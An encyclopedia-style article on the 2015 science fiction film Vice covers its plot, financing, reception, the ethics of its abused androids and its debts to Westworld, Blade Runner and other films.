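# Vice (2015): the film about an abused android who escapes a pleasure resort

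## The story, the makers and the release

*Vice* (2015) is a low-budget American science fiction film directed by Brian A. Miller and starring Thomas Jane, Bruce Willis and Ambyr Childers. It is set in and around a resort where paying guests are allowed to rape and kill manufactured humans. The staff erase these humans' memories every day, but one of them, the bartender Kelly, begins to remember and escapes. Almost all critics dismissed the film, and it earned little in cinemas. It is notable mainly for its plot, which anticipates much of HBO's *Westworld* (2016 to 2022), and as one of the many low-budget action films that Willis, the star of *Die Hard*, made with the producer Randall Emmett. It is unrelated to Adam McKay's *Vice* (2018), which is about the former American vice-president Dick Cheney.

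### Plot

The resort, also called Vice, stands in a decaying city of the near future. Its owner, Julian Michaels (Willis), promises customers "no laws, no rules and no consequences" in a television advertisement, quoted in Roger's Movie Nation's *Willis turns up as a weak second banana to Thomas Jane* (2015). The guests' victims are the artificials, the film's word for the manufactured humans who populate the resort. They are also called residents, and reviewers call them androids, robots or clones. Vice's engineers make them from human DNA, according to Moria Reviews' *Vice (2015)*. Artificials look and react like people and believe they are people. Every day the staff repair the damage guests have done and erase the artificials' memories, a process called a reset, and the artificials then live the same day again. The Chicago Sun-Times likened the arrangement to a torturous *Groundhog Day*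 whose inhabitants do not know they are in it.

The film opens on what Kelly (Childers) believes is her last night working behind the bar. She talks to Evan (Bryan Greenberg), a friendly visitor who encourages her to follow her dreams, and then leaves with her friend Melissa (Charlotte Kirk). A man who had crudely propositioned the two women reappears with a gun. He shoots Melissa and throws Kelly across the bonnet of a car while bystanders do nothing. Both women die. The audience learns only in the next scene that they are artificials, that the street belongs to the resort, and that Kelly has lived through this night many times before.

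The same evening, Roy (Jane), a police detective, walks into Vice and arrests a rapist who is assaulting an artificial. His captain, Kazansky (Don Harvey), orders him to stay out and arrest guests only after they leave, because the resort brings the city a lot of tax revenue. Roy believes guests get used to violence inside the resort and then commit it outside. He also suspects Vice is bribing the police.

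Julian has important clients on the way and wants Kelly back at work immediately. She starts having flashbacks, and the staff recall her. An engineer explains that a reset only makes memories inaccessible, and that he must restore all of Kelly's before he can stop the flashbacks. As he does, she relives every rape and every death. She breaks her restraints before he can finish, outruns the guards and escapes into the city, where she learns what Vice is and that she is an android.

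Kelly's escape threatens Julian's plan to sell artificials for military and commercial work once the public has grown used to them. He blames the resort's brief shutdown on a terrorist attack and sends a security team under Chris (Johnathon Schaech) to bring her back quietly. Chris kills whoever gets in his way. At one point he quotes Maya Angelou's *I Know Why the Caged Bird Sings* to Kelly, perhaps hoping she will give herself up. Roy, in trouble again for confronting Julian, has to investigate the killings, and neither he nor his captain knows that Vice is responsible.

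Kelly finds the abandoned church she has seen in her dreams. Evan lives there, and he tells her that he created her. He used his dead wife's DNA to make Kelly in her image, so that he could have more time with his wife. Julian then bought his company, and Evan quit when he learned of Julian's plans, losing control of the research. Roy arrives after tracing DNA from a crime scene to Evan's wife. He tries to arrest Evan, but Kelly knocks him unconscious. Vice's security team has also followed Kelly, and she and Evan escape as Roy and the team open fire on each other.

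James (Brett Granstaff), a hacker and friend of Evan's, provides new identities and a route out of the city. On the way, Evan dies protecting Kelly from more of Vice's men. Kelly could still leave, but she accepts Roy's offer to stay and help him close the resort. James gives them a virus that will restore the artificials' erased memories, and an upgrade gives Kelly advanced combat skills.

Kelly and Roy enter Vice as a married couple. Kelly reaches Julian but finds that a fail-safe in her programming stops her from hurting him, and his guards seize her. Elsewhere in the building, Roy forces a technician to load the virus. Artificials all over the resort remember what guests have done to them and start killing those responsible. Kelly then tells Julian that she knew about the fail-safe all along and came as a decoy to keep him and his guards occupied while Roy worked. Chris dies in the gunfight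 that follows. Kelly frees herself and hands his pistol to Roy, who shoots Julian. Outside, amid the chaos, she and Melissa embrace. In the last shot Julian's eyes open, and the film leaves open whether he survived his wounds or was an artificial himself.

### Financing and production

Before *Vice*, Miller and his two writers, Andre Fabrizio and Jeremy Passmore, made another Willis film, the crime thriller *The Prince*. KFTV's *Bruce Willis shooting action thriller in Alabama* (2013) reported in November that it would start shooting in Mobile, Alabama, in early December. Until then, Miller had made action films, mostly about policemen. Passmore had co-directed *Special* (2006), a comedy about a superhero without powers.

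News of *Vice* came out of the Sundance festival on 21 January 2014. The Hollywood News (2014), citing the trade site Deadline, gave a budget of $15 million and named Willis and Childers as the leads. Dark Horizons' *Bruce Willis Joins Sci-Fi Tale “Vice”* reported that filming was due to start on 15 March and that the project did not yet have a director.

That order of events fits how Emmett and his partner George Furla, a former stock trader and hedge fund manager, raised money. Their company, Emmett/Furla/Oasis, specialised in low-budget action films with famous older actors. *King of the Geezer Teasers* (Hunt, 2021), a profile of Emmett for New York magazine, described the formula. The producer offers an ageing star a very large sum for a day or two of work, then uses the star's name to sell the film to foreign distributors before it is made. He keeps the shoot short and films where the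 local government gives tax credits that a production can sell for cash. Private investors often put in less than a tenth of the budget, but their money comes quickly and can decide whether the film gets made. *The man who played Hollywood* (2022), a Los Angeles Times investigation based on court filings and internal company records, described the same model, in which a bigger name brought bigger advance sales, which in turn drew more investment.

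According to Screen Daily, by February 2014 Miller and Jane had joined *Vice*, Lionsgate had taken the American rights, and the sales company K5 was offering the film to the rest of the world. K5's finance arm, K5 Media Capital, was putting up part of the money. In just under a week at the European Film Market in Berlin, K5 sold the film to buyers from more than 37 countries. Screen Daily's list includes Scandinavia, Japan, India and Latin America, as well as Russia, Turkey and the Middle East, the three markets that the Los Angeles Times singled out as reliable customers for Emmett's films. Filming had not begun, so buyers were paying for the premise and the cast, above all Willis.

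Willis's terms on *Vice* are not public. According to internal emails seen by the Los Angeles Times, his standard fee with the company was $2 million for two days' work. JoBlo's reviewer guessed at a similar arrangement on *Vice* because Willis has top billing but is barely in the film, and his scenes keep to one or two sets. The guess is plausible given what the company was doing elsewhere. Childers, who has a much larger role in the story, was married to the producer, Emmett, until their divorce in 2017.

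AFI's catalogue entry for *Vice* lists Ted Fox among the executive producers. The Los Angeles Times names a Ted Fox, a former bar owner and property investor, among the wealthy outsiders who backed Emmett. The copyright notice on Apple TV's *Vice* page names Georgia Film Fund Twenty-Eight, LLC as the owner.

Shooting began in Mobile on 3 April 2014, a little later than planned. A former Masonic temple served as the exterior of Evan's church, and the production also used Mobile's docks and modernist buildings. Shots of downtown Miami stood in for parts of the future skyline. The Chicago Sun-Times noticed the empty streets and attributed them to a lack of money for extras. There is no record of how many shooting days Miller had, but the company's next Mobile production gives an idea of the conditions. Scott Mann, who made *Heist* there for Emmett that September, was promised 25 shooting days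 and ended up with 17, according to New York magazine.

The film's budget is uncertain. The first announcement and the Chicago Sun-Times review both gave it as $15 million, while Roger's Movie Nation put it at $10 million. None of the three cites financial records. The $15 million figure dates from before the shoot, when it was at best a plan, and the Sun-Times may have repeated it from the announcement.

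### What the makers said they wanted

The writers described their purpose in publicity material that two Philippine sites ran word for word, as LionhearTV's *Bruce Willis gears for action against both humans and robots* (2015) and as *Bruce Willis Creates Humanoids in Explosive Sci-Fi Action “Vice”*. Passmore had been thinking about robots and had concluded that sex would be among the first uses people found for artificial intelligence. Passmore asked where anyone could draw the line if such a robot were conscious and had emotions as real as a human's, and said, "You can't just create these things and use them as slaves." Fabrizio called the film a revenge story on the surface, but the two were attracted by the question of how people should treat artificial intelligence and by the common assumption that it does not deserve the same rights.

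These promotional remarks are not entirely consistent. Passmore also said that the film "wasn't really placing a judgment", which is hard to reconcile with the line about slaves. Still, the remarks show that the writers had the rights of artificial beings in mind from the start, so reviewers who later found that theme in the film were not inventing it. In the same material, Emmett said the script for *Vice* would take Emmett/Furla/Oasis into "high concept" science fiction. Miller, the director, said Mobile was eclectic enough to provide both the pristine resort and the ruined city around it.

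Jane understood the story differently from Passmore and Fabrizio. In Metro US's *Thomas Jane on 'Vice' and disliking technology*, the interviewer suggested that the film was about violent video games, and Jane answered that it had more to do with the distance technology puts between people. He said that people who hide behind an assumed identity online stop seeing others as human and feel free to be cruel to them, and he mentioned children who had killed themselves after bullying. In his reading, the androids are an analogy for the people on the other end of the connection. Passmore and Fabrizio take the androids literally and treat the wrong done to them as the subject, while Jane's version is mainly about what happens to the people who do the hurting, which is also the chief complaint of the detective he plays.

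### Release and takings

Lionsgate released *Vice* in the United States on 16 January 2015, simultaneously in cinemas and on demand, with an R rating for violence, language and some sexual content and nudity. *The Prince* had come out the same way the year before, and the Chicago Sun-Times noted that even their posters looked alike. The Sun-Times also named a suburban multiplex where *Vice* was opening that Friday, so Moria Reviews is mistaken in stating that the film went straight to DVD in America. The DVD and Blu-ray followed on 17 March. According to DVDCompare, the American Blu-ray includes a commentary by Miller, Childers and Greenberg and a making-of film of just under 13 minutes.

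The film took $1,568,954 in cinemas and $1,901,117 in home video sales. The total, about $3.5 million, is roughly a third of the lower budget figure and less than a quarter of the higher one. That would mean a heavy loss for an ordinary cinema release, but the total excludes on-demand rentals. It also excludes advance sales to the foreign distributors, which were the reason for casting Willis.

One producer told New York magazine that by 2014 Lionsgate's executives were wondering whether the dependable margins on Emmett's pictures were worth the harm to the company's reputation. Asked about the partnership, a Lionsgate spokesperson called Emmett's company "a reliable supplier of consistently profitable movies".

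## What the film says artificial humans are owed

The dialogue in *Vice* describes in some detail what the artificials are and how their minds work, and much of the characters' dispute depends on those details.

### How the artificials' minds work

The artificials are androids made mostly of flesh, because Vice's engineers grow them from human DNA. The Playlist's *‘Vice’ Starring Bruce Willis, Ambyr Childers & Thomas Jane* describes robots consisting mainly of organic tissue, and Slant Magazine attributes them to perfected human cloning. Kelly's DNA passes for a human's at a crime scene.

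The engineers also implant memories and program emotional reactions. The film strongly suggests that the artificials feel these emotions, though programmed fear could in principle be behaviour without suffering. Sci-Fi Central's reviewer complained that the characters keep repeating that artificials have real emotions and feel as humans do. So the artificials are sentient, meaning they can feel and suffer.

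The daily reset hides memories without deleting them. When the resort's engineer tries to stop Kelly's flashbacks, the attempt brings all her memories back at once and fully awakens her.

Kelly's biology makes her a poor test of whether a machine can be conscious. The philosopher John Searle argued that manipulating symbols by rule does not amount to understanding, however human the results look, though he saw no reason in principle why a machine of some other design could not understand. His argument hardly applies to Kelly, whose body is grown from human DNA and whose brain is presumably living tissue too. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) find it unclear how well the notion of artificial intelligence fits the replicants of *Blade Runner*, manufactured people who are biologically almost indistinguishable from humans and have nearly normal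 human brains. Kelly is a slightly odder case, because technicians can also install skills and prohibitions in her as if she were a computer, and the film never explains how the tissue and the software work together. A viewer can accept that she suffers without conceding anything about a mind that runs on silicon chips.

A being has moral status if its interests count for its own sake. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that only its psychological properties (how it thinks and feels) and social properties (how it is related to others) bear directly on that status. In their view, what its brain is made of matters only through its effect on those properties.

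### Three views of the resort

Michaels defends his business on two grounds. According to the review site Film Yap, he argues that artificials are robots and his property, so guests may do as they like with them. *Vice Is Purely Predictable A.I. Fluff* (2016), a review on SciFiHistory.net, reports his other claim, that they are not victims because the staff reboot them at the end of every day. His case is stronger than one might expect from the film's villain. Vice built the artificials for this use and would not have built them otherwise. Each morning an artificial wakes with a sound body, no bad memories and plans for the future, so it is hard to show that she has been harmed if harm means being left worse off than before.

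Roy objects to the resort because of spillover, the claim that people who abuse artificials become more likely to harm real people outside. He has no sympathy for the artificials at first, and Film Yap's reviewer says he hates robots as well as the resort. But his argument has the advantage of needing no theory of consciousness, so someone who thinks of the artificials as furniture can still want the resort closed. As a police officer, he also has an obvious duty to act on a danger to the public. In *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*, Harris and Anthis (2021) reviewed 294 works and found that some academic writers worry about the effects on artificial beings and others about the effects on human society.

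Evan and Kelly express their view mainly through their actions. Evan quits his own company over Michaels's plans and later dies protecting Kelly. Kelly gives up a safe way out of the city to go back for the others. Their conduct makes sense if an artificial is a person and the guests' abuse is wrong because of what it does to her. Schwitzgebel and Garza supply the argument that the two characters never state. They argue that one being can deserve less consideration than another only if the two differ in some relevant way. An artificial being could be like a human in every relevant respect, so it could deserve similar consideration. Kelly has a job, a friend, hopes and fears, even though she was made in a laboratory.

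Evan helps Kelly, but he made her for his own sake, to have more time with his dead wife. Schwitzgebel and Garza hold that people who create such a being owe it more than they owe a human stranger, much as parents owe more to their children, because they are responsible for its existence and many of its features. By that standard, Evan owes Kelly the help he gives her.

The characters disagree about whether the opening attack is wrong, and why. For Michaels, the man who shoots Melissa and throws Kelly across a car has used a service he paid for. The resort has to repair and reset both women, and the only real problem is getting Kelly back behind the bar in time. Roy worries about the next woman the man meets, who may be human, so he would have no complaint left if the man died on his way home that night. For Evan and Kelly, the attack is wrong whatever the man does afterwards, because two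 women go through terror and pain and die.

The scene's staging supports Evan and Kelly's side. The audience watches what looks like a double murder and learns only afterwards that the women are artificials. Viewers who then want to take back their first reaction have to explain why the discovery matters. Schwitzgebel and Garza call this demand the Difference Test. Michaels has two answers to it, that the artificials are owned and that they are reset.

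Ownership is the weaker answer. Schwitzgebel and Garza consider the idea that because a being owes its life to its maker, the maker may end or exploit that life at will, as long as it has been worth living overall. They compare this to a couple who raise a son happily until his ninth birthday, then kill him painlessly because they would rather buy a boat. The couple would never have had him without that option, but that does not excuse the killing. Michaels cannot even claim to give the artificials good lives, since theirs keep ending in rape or murder. Schwitzgebel and Garza find legal ownership about as odious a reason for lower moral status as it was in human slavery, a comparison Passmore also made.

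### Sentience and self-awareness

The official synopsis, which MovieWeb reprints, describes artificials who "look, think and feel like humans", one of whom then "becomes self-aware and escapes". Self-awareness here means that an artificial knows what she is and what people have done to her. Kelly is sentient before this point, contrary to some summaries. In the opening attack she is frightened and in pain while still believing she is a human bartender. Melissa, who dies beside her, doesn't know that she is artificial either.

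If sentience is enough for a being to be wronged, the guests have been wronging the artificials since the resort opened. A standard that requires self-awareness would mean they did not wrong Kelly until her memories came back, or the others until the last act. Most of the literature supports the sentience standard. Harris and Anthis found that scholars invoked sentience or consciousness more often than any other criterion.

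*The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) contrasts the utilitarian emphasis on pleasure and suffering with the view that a being needs rational thought or some other higher capacity, or at least the potential for it, to have full moral status. This second view does not excuse the guests, because Kelly can already hold a conversation, keep a friend and plan to change her life before she awakens. She lacks only a true belief about where she came from. A human whose parents had lied to her about her birth would lack the same belief, and nobody would think it permissible to attack her.

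In the film, the artificials are wronged even before they become self-aware. When Kelly decides to go back to the resort, she thinks those inside deserve rescue, although none of them yet know what they are. Self-awareness matters because it lets her run away, accuse Michaels and plan against him. The plot can give the impression that it also entitles the artificials to rescue, because nobody comes to help them until one of them becomes self-aware.

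### Whether a reset undoes the harm

Michaels is partly right. Much of the harm of an assault comes later, as dread, shame and nightmares, and a reset that works spares the victim that later harm. The film supports this point by showing Kelly in agony when her memories return.

Michaels's argument works only if the harm of an attack lies entirely in its aftermath. But the android feels pain during the attack, and resetting her memory that night does not undo it. If someone drugs and assaults a woman who wakes up remembering nothing, he has still wronged her, and few people would accept her amnesia as his defence. Schwitzgebel and Garza allow that past as well as present experience may be relevant to moral status, and mention an unremembered interaction as one example.

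The reset itself also harms Kelly. If she remembered the man with the gun, she could avoid him, report him or warn Melissa. Because she forgets, she meets him, or someone like him, with no warning each time, and the resort can sell the same victim again the next day.

The repeated killings are a harder case because death at Vice is usually temporary. The staff repair the body and start the day again. Schwitzgebel and Garza discuss the objection that killing an artificial being might be less grave if someone could back it up or replace it. They answer that some artificial beings could be as fragile and unique as humans, but allow that duplication might change how bad a particular death is. Something similar may apply to Kelly. When a guest kills her, she loses that day and whatever she might have made of it rather than her whole future, but her terror and pain are no less.

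By letting the memories survive, the film makes Kelly's side easier to defend than it needed to be. Michaels is wrong about the facts as well as the ethics, because he has been storing up the suffering he claims to erase. A perfect reset would have tested his argument more fairly. The argument would still fail, for the same reason it fails in the case of the drugged woman, but the film never has to show that.

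### Whether the violence spreads

Roy's argument, unlike the others, makes a prediction that researchers could check. No place like Vice exists, so the closest large body of evidence is the research on violent video games. That research includes a theory similar to Roy's, the general aggression model, which predicts that repeated violence in an enjoyable setting wears down people's aversion to real violence.

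Lengersdorff, Wagner and colleagues tested this directly in *Neuroimaging and behavioral evidence that violent video games exert no negative effect* (2023). They recruited 89 men aged 18 to 35 who had not played violent games for at least a year, and randomly assigned them to two versions of *Grand Theft Auto V*. One group had to kill as many characters as possible and earned a bonus for doing well. The other group photographed characters in a version without violence. Both groups played for seven hours over two weeks, and the men playing the violent version each killed about 2,845 characters.

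Before and after those two weeks, each man lay in a brain scanner while another man, secretly working with the researchers, received painful or painless electric shocks. The participants rated how much each shock hurt the other man and how unpleasant it was to witness. On a 100-point scale, they rated the painful shocks about 56 points higher for pain than the painless ones. Over the two weeks, that gap changed by only 1.6 points more in the violent-game group than in the other. The pain ratings were about three times as likely if the game had no effect as if it reduced empathy, and the unpleasantness ratings were nearly eight times as likely. The violent-game group also reacted no less strongly to pictures of real violence. The brain scans add little evidence, because each man's readings in the first session hardly predicted those in the second.

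*Does playing violent video games cause aggression?* (Kühn, Kugler and colleagues, 2018) is more relevant to the crimes Roy has in mind because it also measured belief in myths about rape. The researchers assigned 90 men and women to play *Grand Theft Auto V*, the peaceful game *The Sims 3* or no game for two months. Of 208 statistical tests, three indicated harm, although chance alone should have produced about ten significant results. The belief that women lie about rape rose in the violent group compared with the *Sims* players (p = 0.037), but the difference had disappeared two months later and is not significant after correcting for the number of tests.

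Studies of teenagers outside the laboratory mostly agree. For *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour* (2019), Przybylski and Weinstein asked the carers of 1,004 British teenagers how aggressively the teenagers had behaved in the past month, and found no link between aggression and violent games. Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson pooled 28 samples with about 21,000 young people and found that the games had no appreciable effect on later aggression, according to Royal Society Te Apārangi's *No long-term link between video games and aggressive behaviour in youth* (2020).

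Researchers still disagree about the effects of violent games. *Prospective Associations Between Preschool Exposure to Violent Televiewing and Externalizing Behavior* recounts that a task force of the American Psychological Association linked them to aggression and reduced empathy but found too little evidence about crime. A 2024 study of 3,010 Czech teenagers by Lacko, Machackova and Smahel found no increase in physical aggression, according to The Star's *Do violent video games make young people more aggressive?* (2024). Teng and Bushman reanalysed the data and found that violent play preceded a drop in cognitive empathy, the understanding of what others feel, but not in sharing those feelings, according to the abstract posted by IFP (2026), a research digest. Lacko, Machackova and Smahel (2026) replied in June, in *Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game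 Research*, that this effect disappears under other reasonable analyses. They admit that some of their own results also change with how they score a game's violence, but they find no version that consistently supports the aggression model.

It is doubtful how much of this applies to Vice. A player presses buttons and knows that the figure on the screen feels nothing, whereas a guest at Vice uses his own hands on someone who bleeds and, as far as he can see, suffers. The Playlist's reviewer regards the usual claim about games as a debunked myth but thinks it begins to make sense if the game is indistinguishable from life, which seems right. Studies of people playing *Grand Theft Auto* for seven hours, or even two months, therefore cannot show that the resort is safe. But Roy has little evidence that it is dangerous. He points to the rapist he arrested, but that man may have been violent long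 before he bought a ticket, since men who want to pay for rape are unlikely to be typical of the city. The killings Roy later investigates are not evidence either, because a Vice employee, Chris, commits them to recover Kelly.

A deeper problem with making spillover the main charge against Vice is that it leaves out the harm to the artificials themselves. The more closely they resemble people, the more plausible it is that abusing them trains guests to abuse people, but also that they are victims already, as they are in the film. Roy's argument also implies that he should tolerate the resort if it had no effect on crime outside, though the film never puts him in that position. The Playlist's reviewer noted that the film leaves the idea undeveloped after a short speech, and Roy goes on to fight at Kelly's side.

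### Giving the memories back

Roy and Kelly free the other artificials by restoring their erased memories without asking them. Film Yap's reviewer objected to this part of the story, in which Roy kills innocent guards to give "multiple assault victims their horrific memories back" and greets them with "Welcome to reality".

The objection is serious, and the film itself provides evidence for it. Kelly has relived all her assaults at once, and now she helps do the same to the other artificials in the building, in the middle of a gunfight, with nobody there to comfort them or explain. The plan also uses them, since their uprising is supposed to bring down the resort. That is uncomfortably close to what Michaels does when he decides what they may remember for the good of his business.

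In Kelly's defence, she could hardly have asked the artificials about their erased memories, because they think they are human and the question would have sounded mad. If she had waited, guests would have gone on attacking them every night, and the city's tax revenue gave the authorities a reason to ignore the attacks. The memories also belong to the artificials, who might not have believed anyone who told them to run if they couldn't remember what had happened to them.

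These reasons justify freeing the artificials without their permission, but they do less to justify the method. Kelly learned what Vice was, and that she was an android, only after she had reached the city, so an artificial can learn the truth about her situation separately from the memories of each assault. Roy and Kelly never look for a way to tell the others the truth first and let them choose whether to recover the memories. Even afterwards, the technology that shut the memories away could presumably do so again for anyone who wanted it. The film ends in the chaos outside the resort, before anyone can raise this possibility.

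*Vice Is Purely Predictable A.I. Fluff* makes the related complaint that the artificials get their freedom from an uploaded virus rather than by their own efforts. This is not quite fair to Kelly, who is an artificial herself and helps carry out the plan, but it is true of the rest, who have no say in the plan. Their first free act is to kill the people who hurt them.

### The fail-safe

Kelly is not fully free, because a fail-safe stops her from harming Michaels. It does not seem to protect people in general, since Kelly has already knocked Roy unconscious and the other artificials go on to kill guests. A block that protects the owner but not his customers suggests that Michaels expects the artificials to have a reason to attack him in particular, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that they are not victims. The fail-safe alone does not prove that he thinks they have feelings, since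 factory robots have safety devices too.

The fail-safe restrains Kelly's actions but doesn't change her wishes, so she still hates Michaels and knows why. A manufacturer could do worse by building a servant who likes being used. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, argue that an artificial intelligence deserving the same consideration as humans should have self-respect and the freedom to explore values other than those its makers impose. They worry especially about beings designed to want to sacrifice themselves cheerfully for their creators' benefit. If Michaels had made Kelly that way, she might have gone back to work even after recovering all her memories.

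The android's programming prevents her from attacking Michaels but not from helping someone else do it, so she acts as a decoy and hands Roy the pistol. Her freedom is real, since she chooses the goal and takes part in the plan, but it depends on an ally willing to pull the trigger. Most people would not consider a restriction on killing much of a loss of liberty. This one is unjust because it protects the man who sells her to her attackers, while the guests and staff have no such restriction against hurting her.

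## What the film takes from Westworld and what it changes

Critics traced the premise of *Vice* to *Westworld* (1973), the first cinema film directed by the novelist Michael Crichton, who later wrote *Jurassic Park*.

### The 1973 film

*Westworld* takes place at Delos, a resort in the American desert with three parks that re-create the Old West, medieval Europe and ancient Rome. Guests pay $1,000 a day to live among robots in period costume, whom they can fight, sleep with or shoot. In Scraps from the Loft's transcript, *Westworld (1973)*, a recorded voice tells new arrivals that "there are no rules" and not to be afraid of hurting anything. The resort's revolvers sense heat and will not fire at a warm body, so guests cannot shoot one another. At night, crews collect the day's dead robots from the streets and take them underground for repair.

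Westworld follows two friends, John Blane (James Brolin), who has visited the resort before, and Peter Martin (Richard Benjamin), who has not. At first Peter keeps asking whether the man he has just shot was really a robot, and he is awkward with a robot prostitute, but by the next day he loves the place. The man he shot was the Gunslinger (Yul Brynner), a robot whose job is to pick fights and lose them, and Peter soon kills him a second time.

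Meanwhile, breakdowns spread from one park to the next. A supervisor compares the pattern to an infectious disease and points out that other computers designed some of the robots, so the staff do not know exactly how they work. After a robot rattlesnake bites John, one of the staff proposes closing for a month, but the directors think that would hurt tourists' confidence. Then a robot knight kills a guest. The staff cut the power, but the robots can run for hours on stored charge. The control room's electric doors have also locked, and the staff suffocate inside. The Gunslinger shoots John dead and hunts Peter through the parks until Peter sets him on fire.

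Crichton tells nearly all of *Westworld* from the guests' point of view. Screen Rant notes one exception, a brief sequence that shows what the Gunslinger sees. Whitney (1973) explained in *Creating the Special Effects for Westworld* that the script called for animated coloured rectangles to represent the robot's vision. The effect shows what the Gunslinger's sensors pick up, but not whether he feels anything.

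Critics disagree about how much sympathy the robots in *Westworld* get. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on *Westworld* says the frequent shots of machinery under the skin reassure viewers that guests may do as they like. The Paris Review's *Where Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2016) argues instead that the crude handmade circuitry makes the carnage feel more real and adds to viewers' empathy for the machines. Kermode, in *Westworld*, takes a position between the two. She thinks the film is very dark well before the robots become dangerous, but that viewers who like the two heroes can easily miss this.

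### From Delos to Vice

Delos, the resort in *Westworld*, imitates the past, so its guests can't forget that they are on holiday. The resort in *Vice* imitates the present, and the film's opening attack fools the audience because the streets look like any others. The resort also stands in the middle of a city, which lets Roy argue that what guests do there spills over into life outside. *Westworld* (1973) touches on that idea only as a joke. In its opening advertisement, a happy customer says he shot six people, and the presenter hastily explains that he means six robots. The customer agrees that they may have been robots, then says he thinks they were, and finally says he knows they were.

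Guests at Delos mostly want adventure, while customers at Vice want victims. The Delos staff weaken the Black Knight's left side so that a guest can beat him, and they program a queen to be unfaithful to her king. As part of the game, a robot sheriff even jails Peter for shooting the Gunslinger. Miller shows so little of Vice's customers that Moria Reviews complains of seeing almost nothing of what people do inside the resort. Crichton spends much of his film on the holiday itself, so it is easier to see why an ordinary person like Peter would enjoy it.

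The films differ most in how they treat the robots' inner lives. House of Geekery's *Original VS Remake* (2016) observes that Crichton never makes clear whether his robots know what they are, believe they are human or are aware of nothing at all. In one scene of *Westworld*, a guest in the medieval park tries to seduce a serving girl, Daphne, and she refuses him. A technician watching on a monitor reports a "program breakdown" and has her removed. The repair staff are puzzled to find nothing wrong with her, because she is a sex model. They don't consider that she might not have wanted him, a possibility Crichton leaves open before dropping her from the story. *Vice* is in effect about a robot much like Daphne, but it leaves no doubt that she has feelings.

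Vice also changes why the resort fails. At Delos, the resort in Westworld, the cause is a fault that nobody understands. The Gunslinger kills John after Peter has shot him twice, which looks like revenge, but no character confirms it. At Vice, the artificials revolt because they remember what guests did to them. A supervisor in Westworld compares the fault to an infection, and Vice turns that analogy into a real computer virus, which Roy loads on purpose.

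In the 1973 film, Delos's directors keep the resort open when they know it is dangerous, and Crichton later said the film was as much about that decision as anything else. The Encyclopedia is therefore too generous to them when it finds no suggestion that Delos is guilty of much more than false advertising. But the directors wrong only their guests, whereas the crime of Michaels, the villain in *Vice*, is against the artificials. *Vice* also blames the customers and the city that lives off their money.

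### A copy or something more

Several reviewers thought these changes made little difference. The Playlist called *Vice* a "rip-off" of *Westworld* and thought a one-line plot summary was enough to show it. Moria Reviews described the basic idea as stolen, and The Dissolve called the film a "warmed-over rehash". In *Mire and 'Vice'*, Anderson (2015) named a second source, *The Purge* (2013), in which the United States makes all crime legal for one night a year. Anderson found no new ideas in the combination.

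Vice shares its premise with the 1973 film Westworld. In both, a company sells violence and sex with lifelike machines, repairs the machines overnight and puts them back to work, until they turn on the customers. Both companies also use the lack of rules as a sales pitch.

The best argument for *Vice* is that it makes the victim the protagonist. Kermode thinks people missed the dark side of Delos, but the opening attack in *Vice* makes the dark side of its resort obvious. The harm also drives the plot. Kelly escapes because she relives her deaths, and she goes back because the others are still dying. In the 1973 film, whatever Daphne or the Gunslinger may suffer has no clear effect on the plot.

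*Vice* uses this advantage at the beginning and the end but neglects it in between. Once Kelly escapes, the film becomes what The Dissolve describes as people chasing each other through dimly lit, mostly empty buildings, which cost less to film than the resort would have. Moria Reviews says that Kelly's growing awareness is "shunted aside". In these scenes her memories serve mainly to lead her to the church, where Evan explains the rest, and almost any fugitive with a secret could take her place. The Playlist's reviewer also points out that Kelly has to discover what Vice is when the audience already knows, so her discovery holds no mystery. Miller could have let viewers find out along with her.

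Crichton's film also turns into a chase, which the Encyclopedia criticizes as well. But that chase reverses the situation, since a man who paid to shoot a robot now has to run from it. In *Vice*, armed men hunt a woman whom men have already killed many times, so the chase mostly continues what came before.

### The other borrowings

The Dissolve also compared *Vice* to a poor adaptation of Philip K. Dick, whose fiction was the source of *Blade Runner* and *Total Recall*. Reviewers accused Miller and his writers of borrowing from both films, among others.

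*Blade Runner* (1982) is about a detective who hunts artificial humans called replicants. Slant Magazine likened Michaels to Eldon Tyrell, the magnate whose company makes them, and The Playlist's reviewer pretended to confuse Kelly with Rachael, a replicant whose implanted memories convince her that she is human. *Vice* divides Tyrell's role between Michaels, who owns the business, and Evan, who made Kelly and has to explain to her what she is.

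The Playlist called Kelly's escape from the laboratory a shot-by-shot remake of a scene in *Total Recall* (1990). In that scene, the hero, Quaid, has paid a company to implant memories of a holiday, but the procedure disturbs an erased identity and he fights his way out of the chair. If that is right, the escape is the clearest copying in the film, because it takes the staging as well as the idea.

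The same reviewer thought Kelly's memories came back in a way suspiciously like *Dark City* (1998), in which aliens rearrange a city's inhabitants and their memories every night until one man wakes too early. He searches for a seaside town he half remembers, much as Kelly searches for the church.

The repeated day comes from *Groundhog Day* (1993), in which a weatherman remembers every repetition and the townspeople remember none. *Vice* reverses the roles, so that Kelly, the main character, at first forgets each repetition, while the guests can come back knowing what happened last time.

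The Playlist also listed *RoboCop* (1987) and *The Matrix* (1999) without giving details. The film probably took Kelly's fail-safe from *RoboCop*, in which a similar hidden instruction stops RoboCop from acting against executives of the company that built him. It probably took the way she learns to fight from *The Matrix*, whose hero also has the skill loaded into his brain.

Most of these are stock devices, and a film could use all of them and still be good. But each belongs to a different story, and *Vice* tries to fit a detective film, a prison break and a revolution into 96 minutes.

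### The HBO series

HBO's *Westworld* began on 2 October 2016, more than a year and a half after *Vice* came out. Moria Reviews finds that *Vice* "uncannily mirrors" much of its plot, and the likeness is close. The series' androids, called hosts, believe they are human. Guests rape and kill them, technicians repair them and wipe their memories, and they go back to the same routines. NPR's *'Westworld' Creators Explore The 'Dark Thrills' Of The Digital Age* describes a software update that then gives some of them access to what they have forgotten. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction compares the hosts to the weatherman's victims in *Groundhog Day* starting to wake up, and the comparison fits Kelly equally well.

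The host most like Kelly is Maeve, who runs a saloon. She recovers her memories, plans an escape and boards the train out of the park, but gets off to look for a daughter she knows may be only part of her programming. Kelly also turns back when she could get away, but she does it for the other artificials. Jonathan Nolan, who created the series with Lisa Joy, says that Maeve's choices are her own from the moment she leaves the train (Farmer, *Art of Darkness*).

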